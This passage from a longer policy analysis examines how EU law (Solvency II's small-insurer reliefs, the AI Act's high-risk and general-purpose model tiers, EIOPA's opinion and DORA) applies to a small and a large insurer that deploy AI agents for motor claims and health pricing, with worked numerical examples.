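But it can also, oddly, lead the supervisor to look more closely at a larger insurer than at a smaller one that has delegated more. An insurer with EUR 150 million in premiums and an old scoring model has to satisfy its supervisor about future risks and governance before it can combine two jobs. Insurer A can combine them after a notification, even if its agent decides every claim.

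### The model that disqualifies an insurer

An insurer that uses an approved internal model to calculate all or part of its Solvency Capital Requirement cannot be an SNCU, however small it is. An internal model is a statistical model that an insurer builds for itself and submits to its supervisor for approval. Most small insurers use a standard formula instead. If an existing SNCU adopts an approved internal model, it loses the status from the next financial year.

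So EU insurance law already has a rule that is triggered by an insurer's use of a model, regardless of the insurer's size. The rule is easy to apply because the supervisor approved the model and knows who uses it. A legislator who wanted a similar rule for AI agents would first need a comparable record of which insurers use them and what the agents can do without approval.

Whether a model disqualifies an insurer depends on what the model is used for, not how capable it is. A modest internal model that estimates storm losses for the capital calculation disqualifies an insurer, while a frontier model that reads medical reports and pays claims does not. Capital models are treated differently because a mistake in one can leave an insurer unable to pay anyone, and because an insurer able to build one is unlikely to be simple. Still, this means an insurer can keep the automatic reliefs while using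 an agent that no supervisor has examined, even though it would lose them for using a capital model that it submits to its supervisor.

### Counting small firms together

Solvency II's tests mostly apply to each insurer individually, but two reporting reliefs also depend on the combined market share of the insurers that get them. Supervisors can grant these reliefs to any insurer but should offer them to SNCUs first. One reduces the reports due more than once a year, such as quarterly returns. The other removes item-by-item lists, such as a list of each investment an insurer holds. The insurers that get either relief may not together account for more than 20% of a country's life market or 20% of its non-life market.

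The cap exists because many small firms can add up to a large part of the market. In a country with EUR 10 billion in non-life premiums, it would allow the reliefs for insurers with combined premiums of EUR 2 billion, or 50 firms the size of Insurer A. At 8,000 claims each, those firms would have 400,000 claims a year.

If all 50 rent the same agent, and a faulty update makes it refuse one valid claim in every 100, each insurer wrongly refuses 80 claims over a year. That may look like ordinary error, but together they refuse 4,000. The cap doesn't prevent this because it is based only on premiums, not on whether firms share a supplier. It also applies only to these two reliefs, and there is no limit on the total market share of SNCUs.

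Even so, this part of the regime comes closest to addressing the problem of shared AI models. A supervisor that knew which vendor each small insurer used could add up their claims as it now adds up their premiums.

### When Insurer A rents the agent

Insurer A passes every test and becomes an SNCU whether it uses the scoring model or the agent. Insurer B fails with either system. If Insurer A also sold health insurance and let the agent set the price, it could still pass as long as its total non-life premiums stayed within EUR 100 million.

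The agent can, however, change the figures in the tests, and it can perversely help an insurer qualify by lowering its combined ratio. Suppose a less profitable version of Insurer A pays EUR 28 million in claims and spends EUR 12.4 million on expenses. Ignoring reinsurance, its combined ratio is 40.4 / 40 = 101%, so it fails the test. If the agent then saves EUR 1 million a year in expenses, the ratio falls to 98.5%. If earlier years were all at 101%, the three-year average is still 100.2% after one year with the agent and falls below 100% only in the second. The insurer needs two passing years in a row, so it qualifies after three years with the agent.

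Suppose the agent also wrongly refuses 3% of claims, or 240 a year at an average of EUR 3,500 each. That saves another EUR 840,000, and the ratio falls to 96.4%. The three-year average is now 99.5% after the first year and 97.9% after the second, so the insurer qualifies for lighter supervision a year earlier, even though its customers are worse off.

If a supervisor learns about the agent later and has "serious concerns" about the insurer's risk profile, Article 29c lets it ask the SNCU to stop using particular reliefs. The supervisor must justify the request in writing. The article describes three situations that count as a serious concern.

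The insurer may be breaching its capital requirement or at risk of breaching it within three months. An agent that overpays claims could cause such a breach. If it paid EUR 1,000 too much on each of Insurer A's 8,000 claims, the insurer would lose EUR 8 million in a year. Wrongly refusing claims would not cause a breach, since refusals save the insurer money.

A material change in the insurer's risks also counts if it could lead to a significant breach of the SNCU criteria. The same EUR 8 million in overpayments would add 20 percentage points to the combined ratio for the year and push the three-year average from 96% to nearly 103%. Wrongful refusals would again go unnoticed because they lower the ratio. The directive's introductory recitals describe this ground more broadly, as any material change in the risk profile, but a supervisor relying on them would have to explain why the article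 is narrower.

The remaining ground, ineffective governance, is the most promising for a case about AI. If Insurer A let the agent pay claims and nobody on the staff could explain its decisions or stop it, the supervisor could reasonably call the governance ineffective. But the supervisor would need evidence of poor oversight. Using a highly capable agent would probably not be enough, and it shouldn't be if the insurer oversees the agent well.

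Supervisors may find two narrower powers more useful. They can order an SNCU to review its written policies more often than every five years, or assess its risks more often than every two, if its specific circumstances call for it. They don't have to establish a serious concern first. A new agent that decides claims would ordinarily count as a specific circumstance, so a supervisor could ask Insurer A for yearly reviews while keeping its other reliefs in place.

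Every insurer also has to adapt its written policies after a significant change in the area they cover, and redo its risk assessment without delay after a significant change in its risk profile. The longer review intervals for SNCUs don't remove either duty. If Insurer A follows the rules in good faith, it should reconsider its controls when it starts using the agent, rather than wait for its next scheduled review.

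Insurer A is the first to judge whether the change is significant. Because it is an SNCU, the same person may be head of risk, head of compliance and a member of the board that approved the agent. The rules on conflicts of interest and the separate internal auditor should help keep that judgement impartial. But the supervisor may not hear about the agent until the next risk assessment, up to two years later, by which time the agent could have decided 16,000 claims.

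## How EU law scales an insurer's duties to what its AI is used for

Insurer A can become a small and non-complex undertaking (SNCU) without telling its supervisor about the agent, because the Solvency II criteria are mainly financial. The EU's 2024 AI Act bases most of a deployer's duties on what the AI is used for. EIOPA's August 2025 opinion covers much of the insurance AI that the Act leaves alone, including AI used for motor claims.

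### The high-risk list

Apart from outright bans, the Act's strictest rules for AI systems apply to those it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) explain the two ways a system can enter that class. It can fall under product-safety law, for instance as a safety component in a lift, or it can be used for a sensitive purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment or credit scoring. The list's insurance entry covers assessing risks and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance.

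Legislators included it because a biased assessment can leave someone without cover. They did not include pricing for motor or home insurance, or the handling of claims. According to the law firm William Fry, the Commission's draft guidelines exclude systems used solely for claims management or product design from the insurance entry. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

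An agent that adds EUR 5 a month to a customer's health premium is high-risk, but an agent that refuses to pay for the same customer's operation probably isn't. One possible justification for this odd result is that the customer with a refused claim has a contract and can sue on it, while someone who gets an unfair quote usually has no contract yet. But the right to sue helps only customers who realise that the refusal was wrong.

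The vendor's intended purpose is the one that counts. The Act defines it as the use described in the vendor's instructions, sales material and technical documentation, as shown in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). This definition is harder to apply to an agent that can do several jobs. William Fry reports that a life or health pricing system stays high-risk even if it can also detect fraud, unless the fraud detection is really a separate system with its own purpose.

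By the same reasoning, a vendor that sells one agent for both motor claims and health pricing is selling a high-risk system, and Insurer A would owe high-risk duties when using it. If the vendor splits the agent into two products, the claims product is no longer high-risk, and motor customers could lose some protection.

A vendor can also argue that its system poses no significant risk despite being on the list, but it must then document its reasoning and register the system. Systems that profile people never qualify for this exemption, so it is unlikely to help a vendor whose agent sets prices from customers' medical details.

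An insurer's duties under the Act don't depend on how capable a high-risk system is, but the Act applies only if the system counts as AI. EIOPA cites Commission guidelines that exclude long-established methods such as linear and logistic regression. Actuaries want the same treatment for generalised linear models, the standard formulas that insurers use to turn facts such as a customer's age into a price. Hadjistyllis (2026), in *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems*, says the new guidelines will determine whether life and health pricing models fall within the Act. If the simplest formulas stay outside the Act, capability will matter only at that threshold. Above it, an insurer has the same duties for a modest machine-learning model as for a frontier agent.

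### What the insurer has to do

*Article 26*, on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk site, sets out most of the deployer's duties. The insurer must follow the vendor's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Any data it controls must be relevant and representative. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell customers that a high-risk system is making, or helping to make, decisions about them.

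If the insurer has reason to think the system is dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the system and tell both the vendor and the authorities. It must also report serious incidents immediately. These include deaths, serious damage to property, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. An agent that charged people more because of their ethnicity could cause such a breach.

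Under a special rule for financial firms in Article 26 of the AI Act, an insurer fulfils the duty to monitor a high-risk system by following the governance rules in financial services law, which for most insurers means Solvency II. Those rules are lighter for a small and non-complex undertaking (SNCU), so an insurer's size affects how closely it has to monitor the system, although Article 26 contains no size test. The special rule mentions only monitoring, so the duties to suspend a dangerous system and report incidents presumably still apply in full.

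The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* also requires the deployer to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. This duty applies to public bodies, companies that provide public services, and any company that uses AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance pricing, so most private companies are exempt. The insurer must describe how and how often it will use the system, who could be affected, how they could be harmed, how staff will oversee the system, and what the insurer will do if the harm happens, including how customers can complain.

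The insurer then sends the results to the national authority that enforces the Act. This is an advantage over Solvency II, under which a supervisor might not hear about Insurer A's agent for two years. The insurer also has to update the assessment when its use of the system changes.

Neither article mentions staff, revenue or training compute, so Insurer A and Insurer B would owe the same duties for the same health-pricing agent. They can organise the work differently, since Article 26 lets deployers decide how to use their own resources for oversight. The assessment need not be a large fixed cost, because in similar cases an insurer can rely on an earlier assessment or the vendor's. Fifty small insurers with the same agent could therefore share most of the work. But the vendor doesn't know who Insurer A's customers are, and an assessment that all 50 copied unchanged would be nearly worthless.

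### Help for small companies

The AI Act does give small companies some relief, and legislators extended that relief in 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

The reliefs used to apply only to small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which have fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most EUR 50 million or a balance sheet of at most EUR 43 million. The Omnibus extends several of these reliefs to small mid-caps, the next size up. Their limits are three times those for SMEs, at fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of at most EUR 150 million or a balance sheet of at most EUR 129 million, according to a Council of the EU paper.

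The size limits for small mid-caps may rise. In June 2026, negotiators on a different EU law provisionally agreed on limits of 1,000 staff, EUR 200 million and EUR 172 million, according to European Family Businesses' *Small Mid-Caps (SMCs)* (2026). These would not automatically apply to the AI Act, because the AI Omnibus refers to the Commission's 2025 recommendation, which has lower limits.

| Relief | SMEs | Small mid-caps | Whom it helps |
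|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified form for technical documentation | Yes | Yes, since 2026 | Developers |
| Quality system in proportion to the company's size | Yes | Yes | Developers |
| Simplified version of some parts of the quality system | Yes, since 2026, if the company has no partner or linked companies | No | Developers |
| Priority in any EU-level scheme for testing AI under supervision | Yes | Yes | Developers |
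| Lower maximum fines | Yes | Yes, since 2026, except for banned uses of AI | Developers and deployers |
| Official guidance and advice | Yes | Yes | Developers and deployers |

Most of this help goes to developers. Insurer A is an SME because it has 45 staff and EUR 40 million in premiums. Its investments of EUR 60 million put its balance sheet over the limit, but meeting the turnover limit is enough. As a deployer, it gets a lower maximum fine and some advice. The Omnibus does not change Article 26, and its changes to Article 27 help deployers of every size, who can reuse parts of the assessment they already do under data protection law and will get a questionnaire from the Commission's AI Office.

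The Act rightly applies Article 26 to small deployers. Excusing them would expose a small insurer's customers to more risk than a large insurer's customers face from the same agent. But small deployers must bear the costs of complying, and they still have to find someone competent to oversee the system.

The relief on fines is easier to defend. According to a guide by Standard Intelligence, the maximum fine for breaching a deployer's duties is EUR 15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Large companies face whichever is higher, while SMEs and small mid-caps face whichever is lower. Insurer A's maximum is therefore EUR 1.2 million and Insurer B's is EUR 120 million, which is EUR 12 per policy for both. Without the relief, Insurer A's maximum would be EUR 15 million, or EUR 150 per policy, which could put it out of business.

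Insurers just above the size limits are in the worst position. An insurer with a turnover of EUR 150 million can be fined at most EUR 4.5 million. If its turnover grows slightly and its balance sheet is also over the limit, the maximum fine jumps to EUR 15 million. Legislators extended the reliefs to small mid-caps partly to soften such jumps for growing companies, but the extension mostly moved the jump to a larger company size.

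The case for relief for developers rests on fixed costs. The Commission estimates that compliance for a single high-risk product costs hundreds of thousands of euros, according to ACT (2026), which lobbies for small technology companies. But a vendor's headcount is a poor guide to how well it can bear that cost. If compliance costs EUR 300,000, a vendor with 40 employees that serves 50 insurers of Insurer A's size can spread the cost over 5 million policies, at 6 cents each. A vendor with the same headcount but only one such customer has to recover EUR 3 per policy.

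Both vendors get the same reliefs, although a fault at the busier one could harm 50 times as many people. The Act limits this risk by requiring developers of every size to keep the rigour needed for compliance. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also warns that the simplified form changes the format of the documentation but not the standard the system must meet.

### The postponement to December 2027

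High-risk duties for the listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, because technical standards were late and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. The Parliament approved the changes by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

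The delay is longer for some systems. If a vendor puts a high-risk system on the market before 2 December 2027, the Act will apply to it only once its design changes significantly. The cutoff applies to the vendor's first sale of that type and model, even if a particular customer buys it later. Insurer A could start using a health-pricing system in 2029 without any high-risk duties if the vendor had sold the same design to someone else before that date.

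This grace period suits old software better than agents. A vendor might leave a scoring model unchanged for ten years, but it will probably replace the model inside an agent much sooner. The recitals do not mention such replacements, although one that changes how the agent sets prices looks like a significant change in design. If regulators agree, the rules will apply to agents sooner than to older systems. If they don't, a vendor could keep making its agent more capable without ever triggering the duties.

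EIOPA's opinion does not cover systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, because EIOPA wanted to avoid overlapping rules. Read literally, the opinion and the postponement together leave health pricing with less specific guidance than motor claims until December 2027, even though the Act ranks health pricing as more dangerous. Ordinary insurance law applies to both, and a sensible supervisor would expect at least as much care with health pricing as with motor claims.

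Some lighter duties already apply to every deployer, whatever the AI is for. Since February 2025, companies have had to address their staff's knowledge of AI. The Omnibus softened this duty, partly because of the burden on smaller companies. Companies must now take measures to support staff training, but need not guarantee that any particular employee reaches a given level.

### EIOPA's approach to other insurance AI

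For motor claims, EIOPA's opinion matters more than the AI Act, although the opinion creates no new requirements. EIOPA expects an insurer to assess the impact of each AI system, then choose controls to match. The controls, such as records, tests and complaints procedures, are much the same for every insurer, but how much an insurer has to do under each depends on the assessment.

The assessment covers possible harm to customers and to the insurer. For customers, the factors include how many people the system affects, whether any are vulnerable, how sensitive the data is, and how far the system can act on its own. A system that deals with customers or makes decisions about them counts for more than one that staff use internally. Systems used in compulsory lines of insurance, such as motor liability, also count for more. For the insurer, the assessment should consider whether the system is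 critical to keeping the business running, how many claims and premiums it affects, and whether it could cause legal or reputational trouble.

The table applies the main factors to three of the four cases.

| Factor | Insurer A, scoring model | Insurer A, agent | Insurer B, agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims a year | 8,000 | 8,000 | 800,000 |
| Autonomy | None: a claims handler decides | Decides and pays up to EUR 5,000 | Decides and pays up to EUR 5,000 |
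| Contact with customers | None | Writes to them | Writes to them |
| Compulsory insurance | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Most it could pay out in a year without approval | Nothing | EUR 40 million | EUR 4 billion |

Under EIOPA's approach, Insurer A's assessment changes a great deal when it replaces the scoring model with the agent, because autonomy is one of the factors. In motor claims, that switch makes no difference under the SNCU tests or the AI Act's high-risk list. EIOPA's approach also distinguishes Insurer A from Insurer B, but by the number of people each could harm rather than by staff or revenue. The last row shows that being small gives an insurer little protection, since the agent could in theory pay out a full year's premiums at either company.

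The controls can vary too. EIOPA accepts that nobody can fully explain how some systems that process text or images reach a result. Where there is no suitable alternative, an insurer can compensate with stricter limits and more human oversight. Insurer A might let the agent pay small claims but require a person to approve every refusal. It can also outsource some of the oversight, which is useful for a company with 45 staff. But the insurer remains responsible for the agent, and its board members must themselves know enough about it to take that responsibility.

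The drawback of this flexibility is that two insurers could assess the same agent differently. EIOPA gives no weights or thresholds, so each insurer has to decide for itself whether high autonomy matters more than a low number of claims, and one that wants fewer controls has a reason to rate the impact as low. EIOPA also doesn't ask insurers to send their assessments to the supervisor. In August 2027, two years after the opinion's publication, EIOPA plans to examine how supervisors are applying it.

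Each insurer also counts only its own customers, so nobody adds up the claims that depend on a shared agent.

### Objections from insurers and actuaries

Insurers' main worry was that supervisors might treat EIOPA's expectations as binding, even though the opinion said it created no new requirements. Insurance Europe (2025) raised this in its May 2025 comments on the draft. It also wanted more allowance for smaller companies and asked EIOPA to distinguish between internal and customer-facing systems, between companies that develop AI and those that deploy it, and between generative AI and other machine learning.

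The final opinion treats customer-facing systems as a greater concern. It is still reasonable to worry that its expectations could become binding in practice. A supervisor can ask an SNCU to give up some of its reliefs if its governance is ineffective, and EIOPA's opinion is the natural standard for judging an insurer's AI governance. An insurer that ignored the opinion would break no rule in it, but could end up with more duties under Solvency II. That seems fair if the insurer has no other way to control its agent.

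Insurance Europe also feared that in some countries different authorities would enforce the AI Act and insurance law. Under the Omnibus, the Commission's AI Office will also supervise some AI systems whose developer made the underlying model, except for certain systems provided by financial institutions. Most deployers stay under national authorities. If Insurer A rents an agent directly from the company that trained the model, the AI Office may supervise the developer while a national authority supervises the insurer. The EU's banking, insurance and markets authorities published a joint position on 31 July 2026 that calls for a common approach to AI risks, according to Gazeta Ubezpieczeniowa's *Europejscy nadzorcy chcą wspólnego podejścia do ryzyk AI w sektorze finansowym* (2026).

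A working group of the Actuarial Association of Europe, AAE (2025), was more positive. It welcomed the opinion and argued that proportionality concerns both the nature, scale and complexity of the insurer, as in Solvency II, and the system's potential effect on customers, including whether they are treated fairly and can get cover. The group's note is not an agreed position of the whole association.

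The working group calls the two sides complementary but doesn't explain what to do when they conflict, as they do for Insurer A, a small company with a high-impact agent. If a supervisor averaged them, the insurer's small size would offset the danger to its customers. A better solution is to let the effect on customers determine what the insurer has to achieve, and its size determine how. Both insurers would have to catch wrongful refusals. Insurer A's chief executive could do this personally, while Insurer B would need a team, a sampling method and written procedures.

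### DORA and technology suppliers

An insurer that depends on an agent also needs a plan for when the agent stops working. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial companies to manage their technology risks, which includes testing their plans to keep the business running. If Insurer A's agent is down for two weeks, about 320 claims will pile up. The insurer can manage this backlog if it still employs people who can handle claims, but not if it let them go when it bought the agent.

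Under the proportionality rule in Article 4 of DORA, companies apply the regulation's requirements according to their size, their overall risk profile, and the nature, scale and complexity of their activities. A small insurer can therefore argue for simpler arrangements, but a supervisor can answer that handing all claims to one supplier has raised the insurer's risk profile.

DORA does not apply at all to insurers that are too small for Solvency II (Article 2(3)), so the exclusion should cover more insurers when the Solvency II limits rise in January 2027. An insurer with EUR 12 million in premiums could then leave both regimes if it met the other conditions. An SNCU such as Insurer A remains under DORA.

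DORA also lets EU authorities supervise some technology suppliers directly. They can designate a supplier as critical, then demand information, inspect it and make recommendations. This addresses a weakness in EIOPA's opinion, which leaves small insurers to get assurances from much larger suppliers. Designation depends on how many financial companies rely on a supplier, how important those companies are and how easily they could replace it. A large cloud company fits these criteria much better than a specialist vendor whose only customers are 50 small motor insurers, even if the vendor's agent decides all their claims.

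### Insurer A's two routes

Suppose Insurer A already uses the agent for motor claims and starts selling health insurance to 5,000 customers at EUR 2,000 a year each. That brings its total premiums to EUR 50 million, so it is still an SME. It buys a version of the agent designed to price health insurance.

| | Motor claims | Health pricing |
|---|---|---|
| Class under the AI Act | Not high-risk, according to the draft guidelines | High-risk |
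| Main duties | EIOPA's opinion, DORA, staff training | Articles 26 and 27, DORA, staff training |
| Must an authority hear about it first? | Not under the AI Act or EIOPA's opinion | Yes |
| Start | Already applies | High-risk duties from 2 December 2027, or later for unchanged older systems |
| Do duties grow with the number of customers? | Yes | No |
| Do they grow with the AI's autonomy? | Yes | Hardly |

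Customers can lose more money under the route with lighter duties. If the health agent overcharges one customer in ten by 10%, those customers lose EUR 100,000 a year in total. If the motor agent wrongly refuses 3% of claims, as in the earlier example, customers lose EUR 840,000. The Act's ranking makes more sense if the health agent's prices are so high that people with chronic illnesses go without cover, since the harm to them could far exceed any premium. But that is a judgement about health insurance in general, and doesn't depend on how many people a particular agent affects or what its deployer lets it do.

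Insurer A could get into more serious trouble if it skipped the purchase and had its motor-claims agent price health cover as well. A capable agent might do this quite well with rewritten instructions. But under Article 25 of the Act, a company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the developer's duties for it. A firm with 45 staff would have to document the agent, run a quality system and show that the agent meets the Act's requirements.

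Since the Omnibus, the original vendor normally has to help by providing technical documentation, explaining known faults and giving access for tests. It does not have to do so if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its agent into a high-risk system, and a cautious vendor will put that in its terms. Insurer A would then qualify for the simplified documentation form but have very little of the information needed to complete it.

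## How the EU AI Act sorts general-purpose models by capability

Insurer A's duties under the AI Act depend on what it uses the agent for, but a separate chapter of the Act takes a model's power into account and applies to the company that trained the model. The chapter covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their products. It has two tiers, with extra duties in the upper one.

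### The two thresholds

The Act defines a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model without a numerical threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide one. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, images or video, according to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025). A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* called the test fairly straightforward. The test is only an indication, though, and a model that only transcribes speech would not be general-purpose, however much compute was used to train it.

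Insurer A's old scoring model is a formula fitted to past claims. Fitting it takes a tiny fraction of the threshold of 10^23 operations, and the formula does only one job, so nobody owes GPAI duties for it.

The upper tier is for GPAI models with systemic risk, which roughly means large-scale harm that comes from the most advanced capabilities and can spread through the many products that use a model. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, 100 times the lower figure. The frontier model behind Insurer A's agent would almost certainly exceed that. Legislators wanted the tier to cover the most advanced models at any given time, which only a handful of companies were developing in 2024, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The threshold stays fixed until someone changes it, even as the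 most advanced models change.

### Entering and leaving the upper tier

A developer has two weeks to notify the Commission once its model's training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, or once the developer knows that it will, so the deadline can fall before training ends.

With the notification, the developer can argue that the model's specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. The Act allows this only "exceptionally", according to the amended text published by Osborne Clarke, and the developer must show that the exception applies. A company that had used all its compute to train a video generator that could not plan or write code might succeed. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays in the upper tier.

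The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the higher tier, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It must find, based on the criteria in Annex XIII, that the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. These criteria include the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts), the training data, benchmark results, how autonomous the model is, what tools it can use and how many registered users it has. A developer with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months.

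Under one of the criteria, the Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This is a strong argument for putting the model in the upper tier, but it isn't enough on its own. The criterion is the closest the two-tier system comes to counting deployers. It doesn't measure their size, so Insurer A and Insurer B would each count as one business, although B has 100 times as many customers.

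The count of registered business users could miss much of a model's use if companies get the model through vendors. Suppose 200 vendors build agents on a model and each sells to 50 companies. The model then reaches 10,000 businesses, but its developer may have only 200 registered business users. The Act doesn't specify which number to use.

The Commission must update the 10^25 threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, including better algorithms and more efficient hardware. It can do this through a delegated act, which doesn't require a full new law, although Parliament and the Council can block it. It isn't obvious whether the threshold should go up or down. Lowering it may make sense because better algorithms let developers build a dangerous model with less compute. But as more companies pass 10^25, the threshold covers more models that are no longer among the most advanced,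 which is a reason to raise it. Legislators did not change the threshold when they amended the Act in July 2026.

### What each tier requires

Article 53 sets the basic duties for all GPAI models, and Article 55 adds four more for the upper tier. A developer based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there under Article 54.

| Duty of the model's developer | Ordinary GPAI model | GPAI model with systemic risk |
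|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes, unless open-source | Yes, in more detail |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes, unless open-source | Yes |
| EU representative, if the developer is based elsewhere | Yes, unless open-source | Yes |
| Policy on respecting copyright | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of the training data | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation of the model, including attempts to make it misbehave | No | Yes |
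| Assessment and reduction of systemic risks | No | Yes |
| Reports of serious incidents | No | Yes |
| Cybersecurity for the model and the hardware it runs on | No | Yes |

The open-source exemptions are for developers that publish the model's parameters and let anyone use and change the model. A developer that charges for commercial use loses them, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, and they never apply to models in the upper tier.

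The GPAI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted in 2025, turns the brief duties in Article 55 into procedures. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all GPAI developers, and its safety and security chapter is for those in the upper tier. That chapter has developers write a framework for managing risk, decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, test the model against that standard and report the results to the Commission's AI Office. They must always consider four dangers: cyberattacks, loss of human control over the model, large-scale manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

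The Code also covers the developer's internal organisation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines a commitment by developers to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who own it, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The people responsible need enough staff, money, information and computing power. Solvency II similarly requires insurers to appoint heads of risk management, compliance and internal audit.

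Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined. Developers that sign can use the Code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a technical standard. Those that don't still have all the Act's duties and must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them.

### What developers tell the companies that build on their models

The vendor of Insurer A's agent can't test a frontier model as thoroughly as the company that trained it. Article 53 therefore requires the model developer to give vendors enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties under the Act. Annex XII sets the minimum, which includes the model's intended tasks, the developer's rules on acceptable use, how to connect the model to other software, how much text it can handle at once, and where the training data came from.

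The developer puts evaluation results in the technical documentation, which it gives to the AI Office or national authorities if they ask. Annex XII doesn't list these results. A vendor could argue that it needs them to understand a model's limits, but the Act also lets the developer protect its trade secrets.

The information is for companies that build AI systems, and Insurer A only uses one, so it has no right under Article 53 to see what the model developer told the vendor. For a high-risk system, such as the health-pricing agent, the vendor must supply instructions for use. For motor claims, the insurer depends on its contract, even though EIOPA expects it to obtain assurances about the system's limits.

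Vendors of high-risk systems are better placed because they and their suppliers must have a written agreement on the information, technical access and other help the vendor needs to comply. So if Insurer A uses an agent to price health cover, the agent's vendor can demand more from the model developer than it could for an agent that handles motor claims, even if both agents run on the same model.

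According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the model developer normally keeps its own duties when a vendor builds on the model, while the vendor takes on those for the finished system. But if the developer has explicitly kept its model off the EU market, a vendor that uses it anyway could take on the developer's duties.

### Small developers of powerful models

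The Act gives small developers of GPAI models less relief than it gives small developers of high-risk systems, who can use a simplified documentation form and quality system. Documentation for a GPAI model can vary with "the size and risk profile of the model", but not with the size of the company.

The Act's recitals call for simpler ways for small companies to comply with the GPAI duties but don't specify them. Article 56 says reporting commitments in the Code should reflect differences in size and capacity. The Code's safety chapter extends this to the upper tier, where small companies and small mid-caps can comply in simpler ways and may be exempt from some reporting commitments.

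A small developer of a model with systemic risk can therefore get some help with procedure, but Article 55 does not exempt it. The developer still has to evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

Legislators were sensible not to exempt SMEs from Article 55. A start-up with 100 staff, no sales and EUR 1 billion from investors could count as an SME, as long as no investor's stake was large enough to count towards its size. It could also afford to train a model well above 10^25 FLOP, and an exemption might have excused it.

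Fines follow the same approach. Article 99, which covers AI systems, caps a small company's fine at the lower of two figures. Article 101, which covers fines for GPAI developers, had no such rule when legislators passed the Act in 2024. Under that text, a developer with a turnover of EUR 10 million could be fined up to EUR 15 million. With the small-company cap, the maximum would have been EUR 300,000.

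### When fine-tuning makes a company a developer

Few European companies train GPAI models, but many modify them. They often use fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on their own data. Insurer A might fine-tune its agent on old claims files so that it learns how the company interprets repair estimates.

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes a developer in its own right only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission generally presumes such a change when the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. It still decides each case on its facts, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The one-third rule applies only to other companies' modifications. A model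 remains the same model when its original developer trains it further, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

A vendor or insurer usually won't know how much compute the developer used. If the model has systemic risk, the vendor or insurer can then use a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24), according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

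Insurer A would not come close. Suppose it uses ten years of claims files, which is 80,000 claims, with 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in each. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per token for each parameter. If the model has a trillion parameters and goes through the files three times, the total is

6 × 10^12 × 80,000 × 5,000 × 3 = 7.2 × 10^21 FLOP

The threshold is more than 400 times higher. Insurer B has 100 times as many claims and would still use only about a fifth of the compute needed to reach it. The European Commission intended this, and its *General FAQ* page confirms that most fine-tuning falls outside the rule and that a company above the threshold has duties only for its modification.

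That spares thousands of companies from documenting a model they didn't train. But the compute used in fine-tuning is a poor measure of how much it changes an agent's decisions. If a manager at Insurer A refused too many claims for three of those ten years, the agent could learn to do the same from a few thousand files.

The rules for high-risk systems are different. A deployer takes on the developer's duties if it puts its own brand on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one or turns another system into one, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*. Regardless of how much compute it uses, a modification is substantial if the vendor did not plan for it when first assessing the system and it either changes the system's purpose or affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements.

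| What Insurer A does | Does it become a GPAI developer? | Does it take on the developer's duties for a high-risk system? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes the motor-claims agent | Almost certainly not | No, because the agent isn't high-risk |
| Fine-tunes the health-pricing agent in a way the vendor planned and assessed | Almost certainly not | Probably not |
| Fine-tunes the health-pricing agent in a way the vendor didn't plan | Almost certainly not | Yes, if this affects compliance or changes the purpose |
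| Puts its own brand on the health-pricing agent | No | Yes |

An afternoon of fine-tuning could therefore give Insurer A a developer's duties for health pricing, if it made the agent's prices less accurate for some group of customers. If Insurer A used the agent for motor claims, no amount of fine-tuning would give it those duties. Before fine-tuning a health-pricing agent, Insurer A should ask the vendor which kinds of fine-tuning the vendor's assessment covers.

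### Enforcement since August 2026

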